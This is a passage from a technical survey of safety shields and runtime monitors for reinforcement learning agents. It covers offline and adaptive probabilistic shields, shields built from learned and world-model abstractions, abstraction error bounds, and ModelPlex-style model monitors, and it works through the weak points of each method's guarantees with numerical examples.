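Suppose instead that the ghost chased with probability 0.8 once few coins were left, and that a tenth of the samples came from that stage. The estimate would settle at 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. With 20,000 samples and the τ used above, the interval would run from about 0.424 to 0.456 and contain neither of the true values. More data would only make it narrower. The 95% confidence assumes that each abstract state and action has a single true distribution, which doesn't exist when the abstraction is wrong.

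### Working from old records

A real machine can't be tested with every action in every state, so *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* estimates transition probabilities from a fixed record of what an earlier policy did. The designer must know the transition graph, the unsafe states and the target states. The method puts Hoeffding intervals around the estimates and uses them to calculate each action's worst-case probability of failing to reach a target state safely. The shield allows an action if that probability is below a threshold θ.

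A second algorithm then improves on the earlier policy. Where the record contains enough examples of an action, the algorithm looks for a better choice. Elsewhere it copies the earlier policy, after the shield has removed the unsafe actions and spread their probability evenly over the safe ones. The shield's correction matters because such algorithms usually assume that the earlier policy is safe to fall back on.

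The paper guarantees, with 90% confidence, that after an allowed action the agent can continue in some way that keeps the risk below the threshold θ. This guarantee applies to each action separately, and Heck and colleagues show that thresholds of this kind do not limit the total risk of a run. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action below the threshold. In a state without one, the shield allows the least risky action and any others within a small margin κ of it. The agent can then keep moving, but the guarantee no longer applies.

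The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In Pac-Man, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, for every data set size. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, shielded policies trained on small data sets never reached the goal, but they did not fall into the holes.

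The paper uses rewards to measure safety. Only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a negative average proves that a policy is sometimes unsafe. A policy with a positive average may still be unsafe, because the rewards for often reaching the goal can outweigh the penalty for an occasional fall.

Hoeffding's inequality also makes this shield more cautious than the data require. *Frozen Lake* has 64 states and four actions with up to three outcomes each, so it has at most 768 transitions. After 100 trials without a fall, the upper bound on the chance of falling would be 0.22 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.09 with the Clopper-Pearson method. The experiment's threshold was 0.2, so the choice of formula alone could determine whether the shield allows the action.

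In some benchmarks, the shielded version of the old policy performed worse as the data set grew. Wide intervals had added a hidden safety margin to the fixed threshold. More data narrowed the intervals, so the shield allowed riskier actions, and the old policy took them. A threshold that works well with 100 examples may therefore be too lenient with 10,000.

### Updating the shield during training

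Brorholt and Galesloot build on the offline method but collect the data while the agent learns. Their agent knows the transition graph at the start, but has no observations and no simulator that could put it into a chosen state. By default, it recomputes the probabilities and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can then keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%, and otherwise uses the same κ rule.

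The researchers compare three ways to estimate the probabilities. The first gives a single number for each transition, smoothed so that all outcomes in the graph start out equally likely. If one of an action's two possible outcomes never occurs in 90 trials, this estimator still gives it a probability of 8.3%. The second uses Hoeffding intervals with 90% confidence.

The third estimator, linearly updating intervals, starts from a guessed interval and moves its ends towards the observed frequency. Suppose the first guess is 0.1 to 0.5 and the outcome then occurs in 20 of 100 trials. With the paper's settings, the new interval is 0.19 to 0.23. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses no first guess, runs from 0.13 to 0.29 on the same data. The third estimator needs much less data to become precise, but it gives no statistical guarantee.

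Even the second estimator's 90% confidence applies only to one fixed set of data. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the agent updates the shield nine times, and each update is another chance for an interval to miss the true probability. A standard 95% interval checked at ten evenly spaced sample sizes has about a 19% chance of missing the true value at least once. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier work on estimating such models makes this mistake, which invalidates its proofs. The problem is worst when a program keeps sampling until the result looks good enough, because it may stop just when the data are misleading.

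If the number of updates and the sample sizes were fixed in advance, the designer could divide the permitted error by the number of updates. For ten updates, the earlier bound of 0.013 would rise only to 0.015. But the sample sizes aren't fixed, because the agent's experience influences which states it visits and how often. Kueffner and colleagues therefore use confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to be right at every sample size at once. Their software needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method, but it doesn't make estimation safer, because it collects those samples by deliberately exploring unsafe states.

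### When the cautious shield was less safe

Brorholt and Galesloot tested their method in five small environments, with 100 runs of each configuration. In most environments, the method led to about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. The benefit was largest in the *gravity* task, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes and earned a reward of 30.35. With a shield that knew the true probabilities, it crashed in 4.5% and earned 19.86. With the default adaptive shield, it crashed in 3.9% and earned 8.27.

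But planning for the worst case did not always make the agent safer. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another one, the final policy under the default robust shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The researchers explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early and uses it often, so the intervals for that route become narrow. The intervals for other routes stay wide, which makes those routes look more dangerous. The shield then keeps the agent on the familiar route, even if a safer one exists. An optimistic shield, which plans for the best values in each interval, lets the agent try other routes.

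Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In the aircraft task, updating every 250 episodes led to an unsafe rate of 12.9%, compared with 7.0% when updating every 2,000. In *gravity*, more frequent updates reduced crashes from 8.2% to zero, but the average reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32.

### Looking far enough ahead

A shield that calculates risk over a fixed number of steps can miss dangers that come later. In the *crossroads* task, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows the chosen one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but may lead to an accident. The table shows how the final policies performed with different lookaheads.

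| Steps the shield looks ahead | *Crossroads*: unsafe episodes | *Crossroads*: reward | *Gravity*: unsafe episodes | *Gravity*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, a lookahead of 75 steps worked no better than a lookahead of 6 or no shield. Violations stopped once the lookahead covered the whole road. The paper describes the risk as present at every step, but an even risk that adds up to 40% over 100 steps would exceed the 5% threshold after about ten steps. Most of the danger must therefore come late on the road. By the time a shield with a short lookahead detects the danger, the agent can no longer change roads, and the κ rule lets the agent continue.

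The lookahead has to reach from the last point where the agent can still avoid a hazard to the hazard itself. A designer who does not know that distance can choose a long lookahead, but the predictions will be less reliable. In *gravity*, each increase in the lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward, and at 200 steps it earned almost none.

### The exploration dilemma

The agent needs good estimates to explore safely, but it gets them by exploring. Suppose an action is harmless, but the transition graph lists a fall as a possible result. With the τ for 10,000 transitions, even a Clopper-Pearson interval needs 252 trials without a fall before its upper bound on the risk of falling drops to 5%. A robust shield blocks the action until then, so the agent never performs the trials. Brorholt and Galesloot observed this in practice. Their shield could not distinguish an action with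 evidence of risk from one the agent had hardly tried.

They therefore let the agent ignore the shield with a probability of 5% at each step and pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Without this rule, the agent missed better routes in *gravity* and in a task where an ant has to get past a predator. But over 100 steps, the chance of at least one unfiltered choice is 99.4%, so the shield does not strictly guarantee safety during training.

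The rule is also slow. With four actions, the agent tries a particular blocked action on 1.25% of its visits to a state, so it would need about 20,000 visits to complete the 252 trials. If the action causes a fall 2% of the time, which a 5% threshold permits, those trials would cause about five falls. The agent would then need more trials to show that the risk is acceptable.

Brorholt and Galesloot suggest starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter as the estimates improve, or directing exploration towards states with little data. Both could reduce wasted trials, but the agent would still have to take some actions before anyone knew how dangerous they were.

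The other two methods avoid the dilemma by getting their data elsewhere. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator, where falls are harmless, but the resulting intervals cover the real machine only if its probabilities are the same as the simulator's. The offline method uses existing records, so the risks were taken when those records were collected. Its records for *Frozen Lake* come from a policy that chose actions at random half the time, on a lake with many holes.

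## Learning the abstraction itself

The methods in the previous section estimate probabilities, but people supply the abstract states and usually the transition graph. Other methods learn these parts too, so they can work in environments that nobody has modelled, although someone still has to define what counts as a violation. A model learned from experience initially represents no dangers, so the agent usually has to run into some of them before a shield can block them.

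### From recorded runs to a shield

In dynamic shielding, a program builds the abstract model while the agent trains. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, record the agent's action, the environment's response and the resulting label at every step. In their version of the water tank, the response is the amount of water that flowed in and out, and the label is "low", "safe" or "high". From these records, the program regularly computes a new shield:

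1. It arranges the records in a tree. Each node stands for one history, and histories that begin the same way share their first nodes.
2. It merges nodes that seem to behave alike. The merged nodes become the states of an automaton, which is much smaller than the tree.
3. It adds an extra state that counts as safe, and sends every transition missing from the records there.
4. It combines this automaton with the safety property and solves the same kind of game as Alshiekh and colleagues.

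Merging lets the shield block actions that the agent has never tried. Suppose a robot can reach the same square by going up then right, or right then up. The tree has a separate node for each route. If the robot once took the first route, went right again and hit a wall, an automaton that merges the two nodes also blocks going right after the second route.

The states come from histories, so nobody has to define them. One of the tank's three labels covers both 50 litres and 93, but the flows since the start of the run show which level it is. With enough records, the program could work out the level without anyone dividing it into one-litre bands.

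The standard algorithm, RPNI, merges two nodes unless the records contradict the merge, so it may merge too much when there are few records. Tanks at 50 and 60 litres, for example, produce the same labels for almost 20 seconds whatever the flows are, so short records never contradict merging them. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if the records contain a shared continuation longer than a threshold, which was at most five steps in their experiments. This rule still doesn't separate 50 litres from 60. But a mistaken merge can only make their shield stricter, because without the merge the shield would have allowed the untried action anyway.

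### A shield that limits its own evidence

Waga and colleagues treat missing transitions as safe, the opposite of a conservative model, because a shield that blocked every untried action would stop the agent from exploring. Their shield blocks an action as soon as one recorded response to it leads to a violation.

The paper's safety theorem is much like the earlier one. If the learned automaton contains every sequence of events that the real system can produce, with the right labels, the shield prevents all violations. In ordinary shielding, the designer must ensure that the model meets this condition, whereas here it depends on the data. RPNI finds a correct automaton once the records include certain sequences, called the characteristic set. But the shield blocks actions, so the agent may never record some of those sequences.

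Waga and colleagues argue that the shield becomes safe in the limit. If the agent eventually tries every action that the shield allows, and episodes are long enough to reach every state, the records will cover everything the agent can still do. This argument doesn't limit the number of violations before that point. It also doesn't ensure that a safe action blocked by a mistaken merge will be unblocked, since the agent may never collect the evidence that would clear it.

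The method also assumes that the agent's action and the environment's recorded response together determine what happens next. The researchers removed all other randomness from their test tasks, for example by always generating the same racetrack.

The researchers tested dynamic shielding on seven tasks, with 30 training runs each. On average, it had fewer episodes with violations than either unshielded training or an earlier method that learns a model without merging. Compared with unshielded training, the number fell by about 77% in a car-racing task, but by only 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a grid with a second robot that moves at random. The best controllers trained with the shield in that grid were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without it, and their average reward was 0.07, compared with 0.37. The researchers suspect that the shield had generalised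 too far and blocked useful exploration. In a taxi task, however, shielding raised the share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100%.

### Boxes around past accidents

Merging histories works less well when positions are continuous, because two runs may never match exactly. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) divides the space into boxes instead. At first, the model treats the whole space as safe. As the agent finds unsafe states, a program looks for the smallest number of boxes that cover all of them. The boxes may also enclose a few safe states the agent has visited, up to a set share of 5% or 15%. The program then estimates transition probabilities from the records and merges neighbouring regions whose probabilities nearly match. In one grid world, this reduced 3,200 states to 30.

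In Ji and Filieri's method, training in the real environment pauses when violations become too frequent, and a model checker looks for a counterexample, a small part of the model in which the agent would exceed its risk limit. The agent practises there on recorded transitions and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The penalty makes dangerous actions less attractive but does not forbid them, so the model does not act as a shield.

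A convergence result replaces the safety guarantee. If some policy earns the maximum reward and meets the safety requirement, the agent will eventually learn such a policy. Over training as a whole, the share of safe episodes rose from 30% to 57% in the grid world and from 68% to 78% for a simulated Mars rover, short of the 80% required in both tasks. The grid-world agent exceeded 80% later in training, after its early violations.

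### Simulating the future in a learned model

A camera image has thousands of pixels, far too many for boxes. Agents that learn from images often use a world model, a neural network that learns to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and to predict the next latent state after an action. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduces latent shielding, which builds a shield on such a network. The method adds an output that predicts whether a latent state is unsafe, and trains it on a signal from the environment that reports violations. The network learns the state abstraction, the transitions and the label together.

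Before each action, the shield simulates 10 or 20 possible futures, each two or six steps long depending on the task. If too many contain a predicted violation, it tries other actions, and if none seems safe, it picks one at random. This loses the formal guarantee, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because safety now depends on how accurate the world model is.

An untrained network might label every state as unsafe. The shield would then keep the agent from collecting the experience that could correct the network. He et al. therefore leave the shield off at first, so the agent is unprotected while its model is least accurate. In their grid world, the shield is off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode, later in every second, and in every episode after the 30th.

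The table shows total violations during training. In the last column, the shield looks ahead using the simulator's own program instead of a learned model.

| Task | No shield | Latent shield | Shield with the real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a fixed layout | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Grid with generated layouts | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Car near a cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 |
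| Car near a cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 |

In the grid with generated layouts, the latent shield prevented only 8% of violations during training. After training, it reduced violations from 33.7 to 4.5 per episode, so it became useful only after the agent had thousands of accidents. The agent with the real simulator had no accidents in the grids but ended up with a poorer world model. The researchers suggest that the agent had trouble representing unsafe states because it had never been in one.

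### How accurate the world model must be

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) improves on latent shielding in several ways. The network predicts a cost instead of a yes-or-no label. When the shield intervenes, a second policy trained only to keep costs low takes over. Networks called safety critics estimate the costs beyond the end of each simulated future. The paper also gives statistical bounds on how accurately the shield predicts violations. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Goodall and Belardinelli apply the method to a newer world model and again give such bounds.

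Their shield aims for a risk of at most 10% over the next 30 steps. It simulates 512 futures and leaves a margin of ε = 0.09 for errors in the estimate. It therefore accepts the agent's action only if at most 1% of the futures, or 5 of the 512, contain a violation. The estimate is within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ if

number of futures ≥ (2 / ε²) · ln(2/δ)

error of the model in every state ≤ ε / (2H)

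where H is the number of steps and the error is the total variation between the real and the predicted next state. Half of ε covers chance in the sampling, and the other half covers the model's errors, which can add up to H times the error per step. (The paper gives the second limit as ε/H, but by the H · η bound from earlier, errors of that size could use up almost the whole margin. The condition in a 2024 sequel implies the stricter limit.)

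The first condition causes little difficulty. The formula gives a δ of about 25% for 512 futures, but it is very loose for rare events. If the model meets the second condition and the true risk is above 10%, the risk in the model is above 5.5%, so the chance of seeing at most 5 violations in 512 futures is less than one in a million.

The second condition is much harder to meet. With these settings, the model's error must be at most 0.0015 in every state. The paper gives a formula for the number of trials that ensures a given accuracy when the model is a simple table of counts. For a grid world with four possible next states and a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, the formula requires about 36 million trials in each state, for 95% confidence in that state alone. A sharper standard inequality still requires more than a million. The agents in the experiments trained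 for 10 million steps in total, on video games with far more states.

The paper calls the assumption "quite strong" and suggests that accuracy may matter only in states relevant to safety. That is plausible, but nobody has a list of those states when the abstraction is learned by a network. Training reduces a quantity that bounds the model's error, but this doesn't show that the error is below 0.0015 anywhere.

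The bound does not guarantee a safe run, for two more reasons. The 10% limit applies to each step separately, so risk can build up over a run, as it does with other per-step thresholds. When the estimated risk is too high, the second policy takes over, but nothing checks whether it can avoid the danger. This policy is also learned, and early in training it may be no safer than the first.

The researchers compared their shield with an unshielded agent and with one that receives an automatically adjusted penalty for violations. All three used the same kind of world model. The table gives total violations over 10 million steps, with one training run per entry.

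| Game | No shield | Penalty | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shielded agent had the fewest violations of the three in every game, 21% to 97% fewer than with no shield. In *Enduro*, though, two algorithms with neither a world model nor a shield had even fewer. The shielded agent's best score was also similar or higher in every game, probably because avoiding violations, such as running out of oxygen in *Seaquest*, helps a player score.

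Reward and safety conflict more in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal and the shortest route may lead through a hazard. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) describe how the agent and the shield can get stuck, with the agent repeatedly proposing to drive into the hazard and the shield braking each time. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also penalise the agent's policy for predicted costs. In the easiest task, their three versions averaged between 9,354 and 13,937 violations, compared with 24,996 for an agent with only an adjusted penalty. In a harder task, the shield reduced violations from about 52,000 to about 30,000, but reward also fell from 15.8 to around 10.

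This sequel extends the bound to continuous states. It requires a limit on the KL divergence between the real and predicted next-state distributions, which rules out models that miss real transitions. However, the paper offers no way to check this condition for a neural network.

### A way back to safety

Neural world models seldom give a reliable measure of their own error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that attach a range of uncertainty to each prediction. The range is wider where there is less data.

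They also replace the learned backup policy with a simple controller designed in advance. The controller steers the system towards a resting position, such as a pole standing upright. This position lies inside an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the controller is running.

Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and the controller then ran for a fixed number of steps. The prediction is one ellipsoid per step, which should contain the true state at that step. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set, the agent may take the action. Otherwise the controller acts. Every allowed action therefore leaves the controller a predicted safe route back to the invariant set, which the method for video games does not ensure.

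Each check may be wrong with a small probability, and these probabilities add up over a run. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step and runs of 1,000 steps, the total is at most 0.1, so a run is safe with a probability of at least 90%. Testing such a small tolerance by simulation would take about 46,000 futures per action, whereas the ellipsoids come from a formula. (The paper also gives the tolerance as 0.00001, but its bounds and this sample count fit 0.0001.)

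The bound requires the Gaussian processes to be well calibrated, meaning that the true outcomes lie within the predicted ranges as often as they should. It also requires the predictions to stay close to a bell-shaped distribution over many steps. The ellipsoids may also be too small, because the paper sizes them with the formula for a single variable. In two dimensions, an ellipse of that size contains the state with a probability of 99.90%, not 99.99%. A state outside the ellipse may still be safe, so the true risk need not be ten times larger, but when there are several limits to respect, the ellipsoids alone do not guarantee the stated tolerance.

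The designer must also supply the controller and its invariant set, which requires knowledge of the dynamics. For a simulated hopping robot, the researchers derived the controller from the simulator. With this method, the designer needs to know the dynamics only near one resting position, rather than throughout the environment.

At the end of training, the shielded agents were safe in every test on all ten tasks, across five training runs. Agents trained with CPO, a common method for constrained problems, were safe between 90% and 100% of the time. Those trained with another common method, PPO with an adjusted penalty, had a safety rate of zero on four tasks. The shielded agents did have violations earlier in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated.

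Staying safe also reduced performance in some tasks. When a cart had to move at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent earned a reward of 30.7, while CPO earned 152 and was safe 98% of the time. With the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot still collected the full reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps.

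### Measuring the gap after training

A different approach is to train a policy first and then learn an abstract model for checking it. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) do this in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* using a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. It turns each continuous state into a short string of bits, which serves as the abstract state. The method also produces a simplified copy of the policy, which chooses actions from the bits alone, and the transition probabilities between abstract states. A model checker can then calculate the copy's risk in the abstract model.

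To find out how far to trust that result, Delgrange and colleagues measure the gap between model and environment. For each state and action, they take the total variation between the real distribution of the next abstract state and the predicted one. Let d be the average of this error over the states and actions that occur when the simplified policy runs in the environment. Then

average |risk in the environment − risk in the model| ≤ γd / (1 − γ)

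Both risks are discounted, so a violation t steps away is weighted by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the average difference between the two risks is at most about 0.1. Here the error only has to be small on average, whereas approximate model-based shielding needs it to be small in every state.

The real distribution is unknown, so the researchers estimate an upper limit for d from observed steps. For each step, they subtract the probability the model assigned to what happened from 1, then average the results. Estimating the limit to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 2.2 million steps.

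The estimate works well only if the environment is nearly deterministic. Suppose γ = 0.99, an action has two equally likely results, and the model correctly gives each a probability of 50%. The estimate is still 0.5, so the bound on the difference in risk is 49.5, which is useless because a risk is never above 1. The bound is informative only if the estimate is below about 0.01. An action that slips 1% of the time gives an estimate of 0.02, even if the model is exactly right about it.

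The bound applies only to the simplified policy, in the environment where the gap was measured. It doesn't cover the original neural policy. It also doesn't cover a policy that a shield has altered, because blocking actions changes which states the agent visits and therefore the average. The method offers no protection while the original policy is being trained.

An average can also hide large errors in rare states, which may be the dangerous ones. Delgrange and colleagues show that the risks of two states that share an abstract state differ by at most the bound above multiplied by 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of time the policy spends in each state. If both shares are 1%, this limit is 200 times the bound above.

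The method requires the abstraction to preserve the labels, so the network reserves some bits for them, but the other bits can lose their meaning. In a pole-balancing task, ordinary training reduced the abstraction to only two states, and the researchers had to replay certain experiences more often to prevent this. A model with two states has little to predict, so its measured error can be small even though it cannot distinguish a pole about to fall from one standing straight.

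## Noticing at run time that the model is wrong

The models described so far were written or learned before they were used, but each transition observed while the system runs is further evidence about whether its model is right. A model monitor checks at run time whether the last observed transition is possible under the model. If every transition has passed the check, the safety proof applies to the run so far, even if the model is wrong about situations that have not come up.

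### Turning a safety proof into a check

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such monitors from a proof. The designer first writes a model that combines a controller with the physics of the system, then uses KeYmaera X to prove that no run of this model is unsafe. KeYmaera X is the successor to the program that researchers used on ACAS X.

Their example is a simpler water tank than the earlier one. The controller chooses a net flow f between −1 and 1 litre per second, and the level x changes at that rate until the controller runs again, at most ε seconds later. To keep the level at or below a maximum m, the controller must choose f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

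The monitor has to determine whether any run of the model leads from the previous reading to the current one. Searching through possible runs would take too long while the tank is filling, so ModelPlex does the hard part in advance. It writes the question as a logical formula, with symbols in place of the readings, and tries to prove it. The attempt must fail, since some pairs of readings don't fit the model. But along the way the software replaces the differential equation with its solution and the controller's choice with a condition on f, until only arithmetic is left. The part that it cannot prove in general becomes the monitor:

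```
−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε       the controller chose a permitted flow
x⁺ = x + f · t           the level changed as the model predicts
0 ≤ t ≤ ε                the controller ran again in time
x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0         the level was never negative
```

Here x is the previous level, x⁺ is the new one and t is the time between the two readings. At run time, a computer only has to insert the numbers. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if a run starts in a state that the safety proof covers, and every pair of consecutive readings passes the check, the current state is safe. Monitoring the safety property itself would be simpler but useless, because the alarm would go off only after the tank had overflowed.

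The first line of the formula alone can also serve as a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the valve. A shield works similarly, comparing an agent's choice with the list of allowed actions. Neither checks whether the water behaves as the model predicts. In a simulation of the tank, the controller monitor caught an unsafe command after 4 seconds. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the level rose slightly faster than the chosen flow could cause, and only the full model monitor detected the discrepancy.

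### Checking a car's brakes

Suppose a car is moving at v metres per second towards an obstacle d metres away. Every half second, its controller decides whether to coast or brake. The model states a braking limit: the brakes reduce the speed by at least B = 5 metres per second in every second. The car can then stop within v²/2B metres. The controller may always brake, but it may coast for another half second only if there will still be room to stop afterwards:

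d ≥ 0.5v + v²/2B

That is the controller monitor. The model monitor checks what the car actually did. After t seconds of braking, if the car is still moving, it requires

v⁺ ≤ v − Bt  and  d⁺ ≥ d − vt + Bt²/2

If both conditions hold, the spare distance d − v²/2B is at least as large as before, so a car that had room to stop still has it.

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. The controller can therefore coast until the obstacle is 40 metres away and must then brake. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes reduce the speed by only 4 metres per second each second. Half a second after braking starts, the model allows a speed of at most 17.5 metres per second, but the speedometer shows 18. The model monitor raises an alarm, but the controller monitor doesn't, because braking was the right command.

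Sensors are not exact, so a monitor without any tolerance would constantly raise false alarms. Mitsch and Platzer add sensor error, clock drift and small disturbances to the model to prevent this. But the tolerance can also hide real errors. If each speed reading may be off by 0.3 metres per second, sensor error can change the difference between two readings by up to 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 discrepancy that the weak brakes cause every half second. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one may therefore never raise an alarm. Comparing the speed with its value when braking began would reveal the problem after one second, when the discrepancy reaches 1 metre per second.

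### Whether the alarm comes in time

After an alarm, ModelPlex hands control to a fallback, a simple controller with its own safety proof. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a fallback can recover when the monitor rejects a command, because the system can discard the command before it reaches the motors or valves. But when the model monitor raises the alarm, the system has already deviated from the model.

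The car's fallback is to brake as hard as it can, which it is already doing. The proof that this will be enough uses B = 5, the number that the alarm has just refuted. Whether the car stops depends on the real brakes, which need v²/8 metres:

| Distance to the obstacle when the car first brakes | Distance at the alarm | Distance really needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 90.5 m | 40.5 m | Stops with 50 m to spare |
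| 50 m | 40.5 m | 40.5 m | Stops just in time |
| 40 m | 30.5 m | 40.5 m | Hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s |

Every row has the same model, model error and monitor. The alarm comes in time if the real car still has a safe course when the first contradictory reading arrives, and the fallback takes that course. In the last row, no monitor could have helped, because coasting provides no evidence about the brakes. The shield makes this case more likely, since an agent rewarded for speed will learn to coast for as long as the shield permits. It may therefore brake hard for the first time exactly 40 metres from an obstacle.

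Mitsch and Platzer's answer is a third check, the prediction monitor, which leaves room for a deviation of limited size before it happens. For the tank, it permits a flow f only if

x + (f + δ) · ε ≤ m

where δ is the largest unexpected inflow that the designer wants to allow for. Suppose the tank holds 99 litres, the maximum is 100 and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The original rule permits a flow of 0.5 litres per second. If the real inflow is 0.05 higher, the level reaches 100.1 litres before the next reading. With δ = 0.05, the monitor permits only 0.45, and the tank does not overflow. In the same way, a designer who allowed for brakes as weak as 4 would have made the car brake at 50 metres.

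The fallback's safety now depends on δ. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible without some limit on how far reality can deviate from the model. The fallback kept the tank safe in their simulation because the disturbance was small. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the chain of proofs to the executable program and test the result on robot hardware. This removes programming errors as a source of danger, but safety still depends on whether the model describes the physical environment accurately, which monitors check during the run.

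### Acting outside the proof

A learning agent could also use the time after an alarm to find its own way back to safety. Fulton and Platzer call their version of this justified speculative control in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). If the last transition fits the model, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. If it doesn't fit, the agent may choose any action, because a model that has been shown to be wrong gives little reason to forbid anything. The restriction returns as soon as a transition fits again, whereas the classical shield's paradise state lasts for the rest of the run.

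The safety theorem covers only environments that the model describes accurately, so it offers no protection while the agent speculates or afterwards. A transition that fits the model shows that the last step was normal, but an earlier disturbance may have left the car too close to the one in front.

The researchers tested the method on a simple cruise control task, in which a car has to follow another without hitting it or losing track of it. They trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and then ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. In the second environment, a random jolt moved the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5%. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

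| Environment | Method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random jolts | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random jolts | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The zero in the first row is what the theorem predicts. But the safe agent lost the lead car from 96% of the starting states, so it had not learned the task well. (The paper's text claims that it fell behind less often than the ordinary agent, but the table shows the opposite.)

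In a variant of the method, the agent earns reward during speculation for getting closer to behaviour that fits the model. This reduced the number of crashing states from 3 to 2 at a disturbance rate of 5%, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. These differences are small, and the test was easy because each disturbance lasts only one step, after which the model is right again.

### Starting with several models

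A lasting error in the model is harder to handle. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) changed the cruise control task so that an unknown factor altered the car's acceleration throughout each episode. Justified speculative control crashed 204 times in 1,000 training episodes. The paper's new method, model update learning, had no crashes and earned more reward.

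The new method starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At every step, it does the following:

1. It discards each candidate that the last transition contradicts.
2. It works out which actions are safe under all the remaining candidates.
3. It lets the agent choose one of those actions.

Designers can generate candidate models by editing an existing model in ways that also update its proof. For example, they can insert a number for an unknown braking force, add a disturbance to the motion, or turn a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle.

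Suppose the car from the earlier example has two candidate models, one in which it brakes at exactly 5 metres per second squared and one in which it brakes at exactly 4. At 20 metres per second, it must at first allow 50 metres to stop. If it brakes for half a second on an open road and its speed falls to 18 metres per second, the first candidate is ruled out. If its speed falls to 17.5, the second is ruled out, and from then on the car can wait until it has 40 metres left before braking from 20 metres per second. An active version of the algorithm favours safe actions that will eliminate a candidate, such as this brake test, so it can collect the evidence before the car depends on it.

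This works only if the candidates make precise predictions. A model with brakes of "at least 4" would also fit brakes of 5, so no test on good brakes would eliminate it, and the car would always have to allow 50 metres to stop.

The safety theorem guarantees that every state in the run is safe if at least one of the initial candidates is accurate. A candidate is accurate if it has a valid safety proof and allows everything that the real environment can do after a permitted action. The definition of the learning process also requires that some action always be safe under all the remaining candidates. Nobody needs to know which candidate is accurate, because the algorithm never discards a candidate that no observation can contradict, and every action the agent takes is safe under it.

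It is easier to include a correct model in a set than to choose a single correct one, but the theorem guarantees nothing if every model in the set is wrong. Suppose the real brakes achieve only 3. The first brake test then eliminates both candidates. As the paper writes the algorithm, the agent may now take any action, because a condition on every remaining candidate is trivially true when none remain. The classical shield has the same weakness, and a designer would have to add a fallback for this case.

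The accurate candidate must also stay accurate, because candidates that have been ruled out are not restored. For example, a car that rules out weak braking on a dry road cannot return to that candidate when it starts to rain. This problem could not arise in the cruise control experiment because the unknown factor was constant within each episode.

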